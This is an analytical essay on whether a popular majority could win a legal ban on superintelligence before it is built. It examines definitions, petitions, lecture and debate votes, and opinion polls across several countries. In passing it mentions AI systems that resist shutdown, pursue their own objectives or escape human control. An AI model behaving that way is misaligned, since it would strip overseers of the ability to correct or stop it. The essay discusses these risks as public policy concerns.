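# Whether a global majority could ban superintelligence before it is built

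## What a ban would cover and whose majority would count

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would greatly exceed humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and programming to planning and persuasion. Nobody has built one, but several of the largest AI companies say they intend to. Since 2025, a loose alliance of scientists, clergy, politicians and campaigners has asked governments to forbid it by law. Polls and petitions suggest that many ordinary people agree with them. It is an open question whether those people are a majority of humanity, and a much harder one whether such a majority could get a ban enacted, and kept in force, before anyone builds a superintelligence.

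### What counts as superintelligence

What a ban forbids depends on how it defines superintelligence, and current definitions differ in substance. The best known comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. It covers systems that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The petition's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only that a system outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beats every human at mathematics, coding and writing but still can't run a laboratory or a long negotiation might well meet the press release's definition but not the petition's, perhaps for years.

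Campaigners for a ban sometimes include the danger in their definition of superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti describes swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. (Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that drafts ban legislation.) By that definition, superintelligence can never be controllable, so a ban that lasts "until we can control it" would never end.

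The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the concept of superintelligence. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines; any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can know only what it learns from observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the plain sense of the word, and that a series of models that keeps improving will eventually pass the human level. That reply is probably good enough for an argument about danger. It is less help to someone drafting a statute, who needs a test for a system that doesn't exist yet, and the Statement doesn't contain one. The drafter would have to specify which tasks the test covers, which humans the system is compared with, and who runs the test.

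The proposed bans use "superintelligence" in its older sense, but in the United States the term can now refer to AI in general. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, uses the existing statutory definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition includes spam filters. Trump has since announced that the securities regulator will make the term mandatory too, although, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding rule would need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge. An official who praises "Super Intelligence",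 or a voter who is polled about it, may therefore have chatbots in mind.

### Four policies that share a vocabulary

People who say that they want to "stop" superintelligence may want any of four things.

| Policy | What it forbids | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Developing superintelligence | Never |
| Conditional prohibition | Developing superintelligence | When stated conditions hold, such as proof of safety and public consent |
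| Pause | Building systems more capable than today's | After a set time, or once regulators are ready |
| Mandatory standards | Development that breaks binding safety rules | No end date; development within the rules goes on |

A ban of either kind sets a limit beyond current systems and leaves companies free to work up to it. A pause stops the next model, even if nobody thinks it would be superintelligent. A pause is therefore the harsher policy in the short run, but a ban is harsher over decades. The Future of Life Institute has asked for both at different times. In March 2023 it circulated a letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Silicon Valley ignored the request, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

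Campaigns often bundle the policies, and then nobody can tell which one a supporter endorsed. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, combines mandatory standards with a conditional prohibition on superintelligence worded almost identically to the Institute's. The standards cover off-switches, designs that self-replicate or resist shutdown, and independent review before development starts. Someone might sign because of the off-switch clause and hardly notice the prohibition. Bills can bundle policies too. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist, and create an agency to oversee the technology.

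Calls to slow down do not fit neatly into any of the four rows. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, had 1,386 signatories from AI companies by 6 October, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026). They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to slow frontier AI deliberately, but the statement leaves open when those means should be used. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Miotti thinks pacing offers no protection because slower development would still lead to the same outcome. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay in Persuasion, makes a related objection to pre-release testing and export controls: they suit a dangerous tool in human hands,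 whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives. Even if both arguments are wrong, the signatures for pacing should not be counted as support for a ban.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The October 2025 Statement is the clearest model of a conditional prohibition. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which they would lift only once most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and only with "strong public buy-in".

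Both conditions have to hold, so the ban would remain if scientists agreed that a design was safe but the public still refused it. Normally the opponents of a technology have to assemble a majority to stop it, but the Statement would require developers to assemble one before they could begin, so the ban would also remain if the public were merely unsure. The Statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, how to measure public buy-in, or whose public must give it. It is therefore unclear whether the second condition would be met if Americans consented and Indians did not.

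The signatories are a deliberately odd mixture. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI; Mike Mullen, once the most senior officer in the US military; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; evangelical leaders; an AI adviser to the Pope; and Prince Harry. They don't all read the text the same way. In the statements that Hardin collected, the actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "by far a frontier too far" and the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary". Those objections would still apply if superintelligence were proven safe, so they point towards a permanent ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the text is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures,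 which is close to a call for mandatory standards. The public may be just as divided. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that in the Institute's own poll of US adults, 30% would never develop superhuman AI and 34% would do so only once it is shown to be safe.

Counts of the Statement's signatories differ. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, put the number above 50,000 in the autumn of 2025. One count on the Statement's own website is 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's website appears to give 134,015. Neither website figure is dated, so the lower one may be older. The difference doesn't matter for the question of majorities, because even 134,015 people are fewer than two in every 100,000 alive, and they chose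 to sign rather than being sampled. The list is decent evidence that opposition crosses party and religious lines, but not of how common that opposition is.

### Whose majority

Suppose that a perfect poll reached everybody on Earth. "The majority wants a ban" could still refer to any of four groups.

A global majority means more than half of the world's people. No institution exists to count it, let alone obey it.

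Voters in a single country do have an institution that answers to them, after a fashion. The American midterm elections of November 2026 give an idea of how loosely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters told NBC that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The Democrats won both houses of Congress. A month later it was unclear what they would do about AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on the subject because it would encroach on their own territory. (And a voter who is angry about a data centre next door need not have any view on superintelligence.)

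States usually cast one vote each, whatever their population. The hundred smallest members of the United Nations make up more than half of its membership but hold well under a tenth of the world's population. A resolution could therefore pass when most people oppose it, or fail when most people support it.

The last group is the few states and firms that could build superintelligence. A ban needs all of them to take part, or enough of them to restrain the rest. A majority is not enough by itself, because if four of five capable firms stop, the fifth can carry on, and Miotti argues that a superintelligence developed anywhere threatens every nation.

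The first group and the last can disagree sharply, as a small example shows. If the world had 100 people, about 21 would live in the United States or China and 79 elsewhere. For simplicity, the example assumes that only those two countries can build superintelligence. If 60 of the 79 want a ban and none of the 21 do, the ban has the support of 60% of humanity but of nobody in the two countries that would have to stop. These numbers are deliberately extreme, and American opinion looks nothing like that. In a more realistic split, solid majorities inside both countries would also want a ban, but it would still lack the backing of the two governments if they chose to disregard those majorities.

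### What has to go right

For a popular majority to produce a ban that holds, six things must be true together:

1. More than half of the world's people want a ban, and near enough the same ban.
2. They still want it after hearing what it costs, seeing rivals carry on, and watching the technology approach.
3. Legislatures and governments turn that wish into law.
4. The states capable of building superintelligence agree with one another to refrain.
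5. Each of them can check that the others comply.
6. Somebody can stop a violator before the violator finishes.

If each of the six requirements had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all six would hold about 26% of the time. The 80% is invented, and the real chances are surely uneven, but the arithmetic shows how someone can find every step plausible and all six together unlikely. The list is less rigid than this calculation implies. Good means of checking would make agreement easier to reach, so progress on the fifth requirement helps the fourth. Two governments that were frightened enough of their own laboratories could also strike a deal without consulting anyone, though their ban would not have a popular majority behind it and would still need checking and enforcement.

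### Why the ban has to come first

Most regulation does some good even when it comes late, as traffic law did, but supporters of a ban think superintelligence must be prohibited before it is built. They argue that a law would not restrain a system beyond human control, and that a government that did control one might be too powerful for anyone else to coerce.

The deadline for a ban may fall before superintelligence itself. Hinton, Bengio and more than a dozen others, including Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, have written a paper on what they call an intelligence explosion, a speed-up that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. According to MK's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), which draws on The Guardian, once AI systems match experts at AI research, a single developer commands the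 equivalent of millions of top researchers and can quickly put the improved systems they produce to work. Hinton and his co-authors warn that the opportunity to act may close after that starts. They call the consequences uncertain, partly because new supply chains take time to build. Still, if they are roughly right, a ban that arrives after AI research is automated may already be too late.

The events most likely to create an overwhelming majority for a ban could also leave that majority unable to stop superintelligence. In September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, signed a letter asking it to treat AI as an emergency. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* reports the signatories' warning that the chance to act may have passed once most people can see the danger for themselves.

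Views on how close superintelligence is range from imminent to never. The Royal Society letter puts models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the level of the top human mathematicians in many parts of the subject. In late November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, said that "Superintelligence is arriving", while the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams also quotes, sees "no risk" that it is coming at all. According to Hardin's release, leading experts expect it in less than ten years. None of these views settles much, because Wang's company is one of the builders and the mathematicians are only inferring that the systems are as strong in other fields. The timing makes a large practical difference to a ban. Hinton gives Congress "maybe a year" to act, and arms treaties between rival powers offer little hope that all six requirements could be met in that time. Ten years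 would at least leave room for diplomacy at its ordinary pace.

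## Votes taken at lectures, debates and reader polls

Years before the Statement on Superintelligence, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis asked his lecture audiences more bluntly whether godlike machines should be built. De Garis built artificial brains at universities in the United States and later China. The prospect of godlike machines filled him with "religious awe", de Garis (2001) wrote in *The Artilect War*, but some of the possible outcomes terrified him. He called such machines artilects, short for artificial intellects, and expected humanity to divide into Cosmists, who want them built, and Terrans, who want them prevented.

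### De Garis's audiences

De Garis usually ended his talks with a yes-or-no vote. His 2008 paper *The Artilect War* says he asked whether people personally felt that humanity should build artilects, despite the risk that highly advanced ones might decide to wipe out humanity. The result was usually around 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60. He concluded that such an even split would make the conflict between the two camps, which he expects to end in war, "all the more divisive and bitter".

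His paper gives no dates, places or numbers of voters for these results. The missing places matter because de Garis had lived in seven countries by the time Danaylov (2012) interviewed him for *Hugo de Garis on AI*, and a Cosmist majority in China with a Terran majority in America would be a very different finding from an even split in both.

Without the number of voters, it's also impossible to tell whether his audiences differed from one another at all. For a random sample of 100 people from an evenly divided population, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. About 95% of such samples fall within two standard errors of the true value, or between roughly 40% and 60%, so everything de Garis reports could be the same even split plus chance. If his audiences were nearer 400, chance would explain only results between about 45% and 55%, and a 60/40 vote would mean that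 the people in that room really did think differently from that population.

But de Garis's audiences were not random samples. They had chosen to attend a lecture about godlike machines at a time when, by his own account, the debate was still mostly among technologists. They also voted just after hearing him explain at length why he was torn between awe and horror, which might well have split the room evenly whatever people thought beforehand. He mentions no vote at the start of a talk, so there is nothing to compare the final vote with.

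### What an even split implies

Even if humanity did divide 50/50, bitterness would not necessarily follow. Suppose that in one group of 100 people, 50 would fight to get artilects built and 50 would fight to prevent it. In another group of 100, everyone is torn and might answer differently next week. Both groups vote about 50/50, but only the first is heading for a conflict.

De Garis's audiences sound more like the second group. He noticed that most people, like himself, were "highly ambivalent". He expects opinions to harden as robots become visibly smarter every year, so he could still be right about the conflict, but the votes are not evidence for that forecast. If anything, they suggest that either side could still have persuaded a large part of his audience, which would make a majority easier for a campaign to win than to keep.

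De Garis's question has another problem that matters more for a ban, which is that it states the danger but offers no option to wait. People who would build artilects only after someone had shown them to be safe must choose between a yes that accepts the risk of extinction and a no that sounds permanent. This group may be large. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, it made up 34% of US adults, and another 30% would never develop superhuman AI. If that poll had offered only yes and no, between 30% and 64% could have voted no. De Garis's Terrans could therefore include supporters of both a permanent ban and a conditional one, in unknown proportions, and some of his Cosmists might also have preferred to wait.

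### A reader poll with an option to wait

The website Live Science did include such an option in a poll that it published on 5 September 2025. It asked readers whether AI should be allowed to reach the singularity, the hypothetical point at which a superintelligent system can improve itself and escape human control. Live Science's *There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle* gives the results from 1,787 readers:

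- 46% wanted to stop AI development now because the risks are too great.
- 30% wanted to delay it until proper safeguards exist.
- 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks.
- 5% thought the question didn't matter because the singularity will never come.

(Live Science doesn't account for the other 10%.) Together, the first two answers make up 76%, far from an even split. Both the wording and the voters have changed since 2008, so the results don't show that opinion has swung towards the Terrans. The most popular answer would stop AI development altogether, which goes well beyond a ban on superintelligence. Delay, which 30% chose, is closer to a conditional prohibition.

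Many commenters on the poll thought it was already too late for a halt, which is where the "genie" in the headline comes from. People who want a halt but think it hopeless may do little to bring it about.

Live Science's readers decided for themselves whether to vote, and this self-selection can produce a much larger error than chance does. In a random sample of 1,787 readers, the margin of error on the 46% would be a little over two points. But if readers who want to stop AI were twice as likely to vote as other readers, 46% of the votes would correspond to only about 30% of readers. The sample is already large for an opinion poll, and ten times as many votes would not correct this error, because the extra voters would have selected themselves in the same way. Even a perfect count of Live Science's readers would cover only people who read a popular science site in English.

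Self-selection can also decide which side has the majority. Vice's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence* covers an earlier public debate, in which Martine Rothblatt, the founder of Sirius XM, and the futurist James Hughes defended the promise of AI against two sceptics. By the end, the audience in the hall favoured the sceptics by 59% to 30%. A small online vote on the same motion favoured Rothblatt and Hughes by 60% to 40%, so either result alone could have been mistaken for the public's view.

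### The Munk Debate

An audience may be unusual, but if it votes before and after hearing the arguments, any change in its vote is at least some evidence of the arguments' effect.

The best-known of these votes was taken at a Munk Debates event in Toronto on 22 June 2023, on the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat. As Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* recounts, the physicist Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for the resolution before a sold-out hall, against Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the resolution and 33% disagreed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a final swing of three points against it, which implies about 64% to 36%. Under Munk Debates' rules, the side that gains ground wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though almost two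 thirds of the audience still agreed with the resolution.

The three-point swing is a net change, and people who switch in opposite directions cancel out, so more than 3% of the audience may have changed their opinions. A notice from Munk Debates (2023), which links to coverage by The Hub, puts the share who did at only 3%. If 10% of each side had changed their minds, the supporters would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, ending at 63.6%, almost exactly the official result. The arguments on the two sides would then have been equally persuasive, and support would have fallen only because the larger camp had more people to lose.

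It is also unclear whether opinion moved at all. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, and the organisers had to collect the second vote by email. One commenter in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suspects that the change is within the margin of error for that reason. If 60% of the supporters and 69% of the opponents answered the email, the vote would fall from 67% to 64% without anyone changing their mind. An early published figure for the closing vote was 61%, which differs from the official 64% by as much as the official swing.

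The debate is decent evidence that a strong majority of one paying audience took the danger seriously and that two prominent sceptics did not persuade them otherwise. It is little evidence of support for a ban, because someone can think that AI poses an existential threat and still prefer mandatory standards, or think that a ban would only leave the technology to a rival.

### A book talk at Harvard

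*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) followed individuals at a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026 to find out who changed their mind. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke about the book for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

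About 180 people came, and they could fill in the same anonymous survey before and after. Of these, 129 completed it before and 113 after, and Kestin and Soares could match the responses of 89 people. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction, or some similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.

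The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%. That sounds dramatic, but a median can jump a whole range when only a few people in the middle move. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The less people had known about the subject beforehand, the likelier they were to move up:

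| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Mean shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject before.) The fall among the experts comes from two people, so it could easily be due to chance.

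Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and people's estimates before the event. The newcomers therefore began at about the same level as everyone else and finished above the people who knew the arguments best, which counts against the idea that they were catching up with the better informed. Some newcomers may have been weighing considerations that better-informed people had already taken into account. Others may have been impressed by a confident speaker an hour earlier, and there was no later survey to show whether the effect lasted. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose more than anyone else's, by 0.8 on a five-point scale.

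Soares gave the talk and reported on its effect with Kestin. The survey was anonymous, but they acknowledge that people who have just heard a case for alarm may feel some pressure to report more alarm. The results may also be skewed because 40 people filled in only the first survey, and those who were least convinced may have been the most likely to leave.

Taken with the Munk Debate, the study suggests that the choice of speakers affects the vote. The vote moved towards the advocate when he appeared alone with a moderator to test him, but when two advocates faced two prominent sceptics, it drifted slightly towards the sceptics, if it moved at all. Two events with different questions can't establish a rule, but a campaign that used the Harvard figures to predict how voters would react to a national debate against well-funded opponents would probably be disappointed.

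The Harvard study also has the clearest measurement of how unusual such audiences are. Kestin and Soares asked, in the exact wording of earlier surveys, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, as did 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Among the 89 people at the book talk, 93% agreed before Soares spoke and 96% agreed afterwards, a net gain of two people. Before the talk, agreement was already 53 points higher than among the Harvard undergraduates. Some of that gap must come from differences in age and occupation, since only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and from the two years between the surveys, during which AI improved a great deal. But much of it probably comes from who chooses to attend a talk about human extinction.

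## What representative polls find, and how much of the world they cover

In a representative poll, the pollster chooses whom to ask or weights the answers afterwards so that the sample matches the population, whereas people at a lecture have chosen to be there. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, for example, draws on a survey of 2,911 UK adults in December 2025. The survey deliberately included extra Black British and South-East Asian adults and extra voters from marginal constituencies. The results were then weighted by age, gender, region, ethnicity and education to match the adult population.

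Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster has measured. Many polls use online panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. If those members are keener on technology than other people of the same age and education, weighting won't correct for it. But hardly anyone joins a general survey panel to hear about human extinction, so these polls avoid the worst problem with the audience votes.

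### What Americans say about superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, shortly before it launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Respondents first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, then answered questions that covered both benefits and risks.

The best-known result is the 64% in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which describes the figure in two ways. In the highlights, the 64% includes people who would wait for proof of safety and people who would never develop superhuman AI. Further down, it appears to cover only the first group, with the second counted separately. Transformer published shares of 34% and 30% for the two groups, which add up to 64%, so the highlights must be right. Another 5% wanted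 development "as quickly as possible". The remaining 31% presumably preferred something in between or had no opinion.

The same survey asked about expert-level AI, which would match top human professionals without greatly exceeding them:

| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
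| Both answers together | 57% | 64% |

The total share who object is only seven points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, but the share who say it should never be built nearly doubles. Most Americans who object to superhuman AI seem to object to expert-level AI too, but less firmly. A ban that begins at superintelligence would therefore start later than many of its supporters would like.

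Other answers in the survey are less consistent. On separate questions, 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. These shares total 137%, so at least 37% of respondents endorsed both. Perhaps they want a pause first and slow development later. Or they may have agreed with whatever sounded cautious, as survey respondents often do, in which case neither figure is good evidence of which policy they would choose.

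Forty-nine percent of respondents expected somebody to develop superhuman AI within five years. When the Institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, very narrowly ahead of national government agencies.

In a newer American poll, conducted in September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about an actual proposal, the Sanders-Casar bill. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported the proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently, and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans, which is remarkable for a bill from two politicians on the left.

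In the Institute's poll a year earlier, only 30% of Americans chose "never" for superhuman AI, whereas 68% now backed a bill that would prohibit superintelligence permanently. Opinion may have hardened in the meantime, but differences between the questions could explain most of the gap. The Institute let people choose between waiting and never. Data for Progress, like de Garis, offered no option to wait, so a voter who wanted a conditional prohibition had to accept a permanent one or oppose the whole bill. In the Institute's poll, the people who chose either answer add up to 64%, close to the bill's 68%. The simplest reading is that about two thirds of Americans will support some ban when a pollster describes one to them, and that perhaps half of those people want it to be permanent.

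### Britain

In January 2025, before either American poll, YouGov surveyed British adults for ControlAI and found that 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. That wording covers more than superintelligence, since such a law would also ban systems only slightly smarter than people.

According to *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, 21% of UK adults thought that creating superintelligence was a good idea. Some of the other 79% must have been unsure rather than opposed, and 40% did not know that leading AI companies were aiming for it. Either a campaign for a ban or the companies themselves could win over many of the people who had not heard of the plan.

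By December 2025, Diffusion.Au's headline finding was that the public is worried about AI and wants it controlled. This confirms the sentiment behind ControlAI's result but not the 60% figure, because someone who wants AI controlled could be satisfied with mandatory standards.

### A pause or continued development in six countries

Public First, a London research firm, conducted the widest recent poll to ask about stopping AI development, for Politico, between 13 and 15 September 2026. It interviewed more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. In the main question, respondents chose between two policies or said they didn't know. One policy was to pause further development to reduce the risks, on the grounds that AI is already good enough. The other was to continue development for the sake of "significant benefits".

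In every country polled, more people supported a pause in AI development than wanted development to continue. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while between 30% and 40% in each country wanted development to continue.

Whether that makes a majority depends on how one counts the undecided. Digi24's Romanian account of the poll begins by saying that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want development suspended. topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek account of the same results, describes them as relative majorities, meaning the largest group but not necessarily more than half. The Greek description is the accurate one, because the margin of error with about 2,000 respondents is roughly 2.2 points,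 which makes even the British 51% indistinguishable from half.

Among people who gave an opinion, however, a majority supported the pause in all six countries. Among all respondents, the lowest support for the pause in any country was 45%, and the highest support for continuing was 40%. Even if both figures came from the same country, 53% of those who gave an opinion there (45 out of 85) would support the pause.

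The American results are available in more detail. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the answers of 2,064 US adults by their vote in the 2024 presidential election:

| Answer | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue development | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| Don't know | 22% | 16% | 13% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 61% | 72% |

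The share of undecided people is larger among all adults than among either group of voters, so people who voted for neither candidate, most of whom didn't vote at all, must have been much less certain. Trump and Harris voters make up about 57% of American adults. If the sample had the same proportions, about a third of everyone else must have answered "don't know". These people could decide a referendum, but legislators worry less about people who rarely vote.

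The last row shows that at least 15% of American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity but didn't choose a pause, since 63% see such a risk and only 48% want a pause. Among Trump voters, the share is at least 17%.

Public First found 48% support and Data for Progress found 68%, although the two polls were published only a week apart. Some of the difference comes from whom they asked. Data for Progress polled likely voters, who resemble people who voted in 2024. Averaging the results for Trump and Harris voters in Public First's poll gives 51% support for a pause, which closes only three of the 20 points. Alarming news cannot explain the rest, because the poll whose respondents had more reason to be alarmed found less support. Public First began interviewing shortly after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that superhuman systems could kill everyone. Data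 for Progress published its results the day after he resigned, so it had probably finished most of its interviews by then. Most of the gap must therefore come from the questions, and one obvious possible reason is that Public First mentioned the benefits of continuing development.

Neither figure measures support for a ban on superintelligence alone. The 48% could underestimate that support, because some of the 31% who want development to continue might still accept a limit further ahead. It could also overestimate it, because some people may want only a pause of a year or two.

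Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Politico that the results fit the usual pattern of a technology panic, with few harms today and much fear of the future. He noted that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI, and he expects their fear to fade with experience. Inexperience probably explains some of the fear, but it doesn't explain the rest well. Respondents in all six countries tended to think that AI researchers who warn of extinction are sincere rather than marketing their products, and using AI more would not obviously change that view.

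### Falling behind other countries

Public First also asked whether people would let their own country fall behind in AI for the sake of safety. In Canada and Britain, 53% would accept this, even if it meant giving up a technological advantage to other countries. But nearly half of Trump voters said the United States should not let itself fall behind, even if staying ahead means taking risks.

The Canadian and British answers are encouraging for a ban, but neither country leads in AI. *People around the world see a winner on AI* reports another Public First poll, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which respondents in Canada, Britain and France saw China as the leading AI power. Britons who accept second place for Britain may therefore feel they have little to lose. Just over half of Americans thought their own country was ahead, so an American who gives the same answer may be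 accepting the loss of a lead.

Those Trump voters could defeat a ban that applied only to the United States. They would not necessarily oppose a treaty that also stopped China, because no country would fall behind if every country stopped. The poll question doesn't offer that option, so it measures support for the United States holding back alone, which is the hardest kind of support to win.

### Who paid for the polls

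Many of the polls with the most direct questions about a ban come from organisations that campaign for one, such as the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. Data for Progress does not campaign for a ban, but it mostly works for the side of American politics that wrote the bill.

A sponsor can influence a poll's result without falsifying anything, by choosing the question, what respondents read beforehand, and which answers to publish. An older US survey gives a rough idea of how much wording can matter. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 51% of the population would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it, while YouGov had found between 58% and 61% support with several other wordings. Rethink Priorities suggests that its somewhat more neutral framing may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that 20% of people in its estimate were neutral,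 and some of them might have supported a pause if they had been required to take a side.

If more neutral wording lowered support in every campaign poll by the same seven to ten points, the Institute's 64% would fall to between 54% and 57%, still a majority, and ControlAI's 60% would fall to between 50% and 53%, barely a majority. This correction is crude, because nobody has shown that the campaigners' questions are slanted as much as YouGov's, or slanted at all.

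Pollsters without a stake in a ban find the same worry about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and that 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, in which eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

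The sponsors therefore did not invent the public's unease. But safety standards drew more support in the Quinnipiac poll than any ban or pause has in the American polls above. Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at Quinnipiac's School of Computing and Engineering, noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. A law against misuse might address that worry better than a ban on superintelligence.

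Companies also pay for polls. Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google's survey *Our Life With AI*. The title suggests how a sponsor can shape a poll through its choice of questions. A company that sells AI has good reason to ask what people do with it, just as a campaign group has good reason to ask whether people think it might kill them, and both can get honest answers that help their case.

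### The share of humanity in six countries

The six countries in Politico's poll have about 655 million inhabitants, or 7.9% of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. Their share of the world's adults is nearer 9%, because children make up a larger share of the population in poorer countries. The American and British polls cover no additional countries.

The poll provides almost no evidence about whether a global majority wants a pause, because the six countries hold only 7.9% of the world's people. If about 48% of people in those countries want a pause, they make up 3.8% of humanity. For half of the world to want one, support elsewhere would have to reach (50 − 3.8) / 92.1, or 50.2%. Even if everyone in the six countries wanted a pause, support elsewhere would still have to reach about 46%.

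India and China matter far more to the total. Together they have about 2.9 billion inhabitants, or 35% of humanity. The table assumes 48% support in Politico's six countries and shows how much support a pause would need in all the remaining countries, which hold the other 57%:

| Support in China and India | Support needed in the remaining countries |
|---|---|
| 30% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 38% |

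The figures in the first column are invented, but their range is not absurd. A campaign that won over India and China could lose badly almost everywhere else and still reach a global majority, while one that failed in both would need a landslide across Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and the rest of the world.

The six countries are also a poor guide to other countries, because opinion differs even within the West. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey of nine countries in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of respondents were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. The article concludes that people want rules rather than bans.

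That conclusion seems at odds with the 45% of Germans who chose a pause in Politico's poll, but people who can't decide whether AI is good or bad may well prefer to wait. Their support would probably be less firm than that of people who have decided. Extending the American figures to Germany would have overstated hostility to AI there, and extending them to India would be much riskier.

### China, India and other populous countries

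Surveys that cover more of humanity mostly ask about AI in general, and they don't agree on whether people like it.

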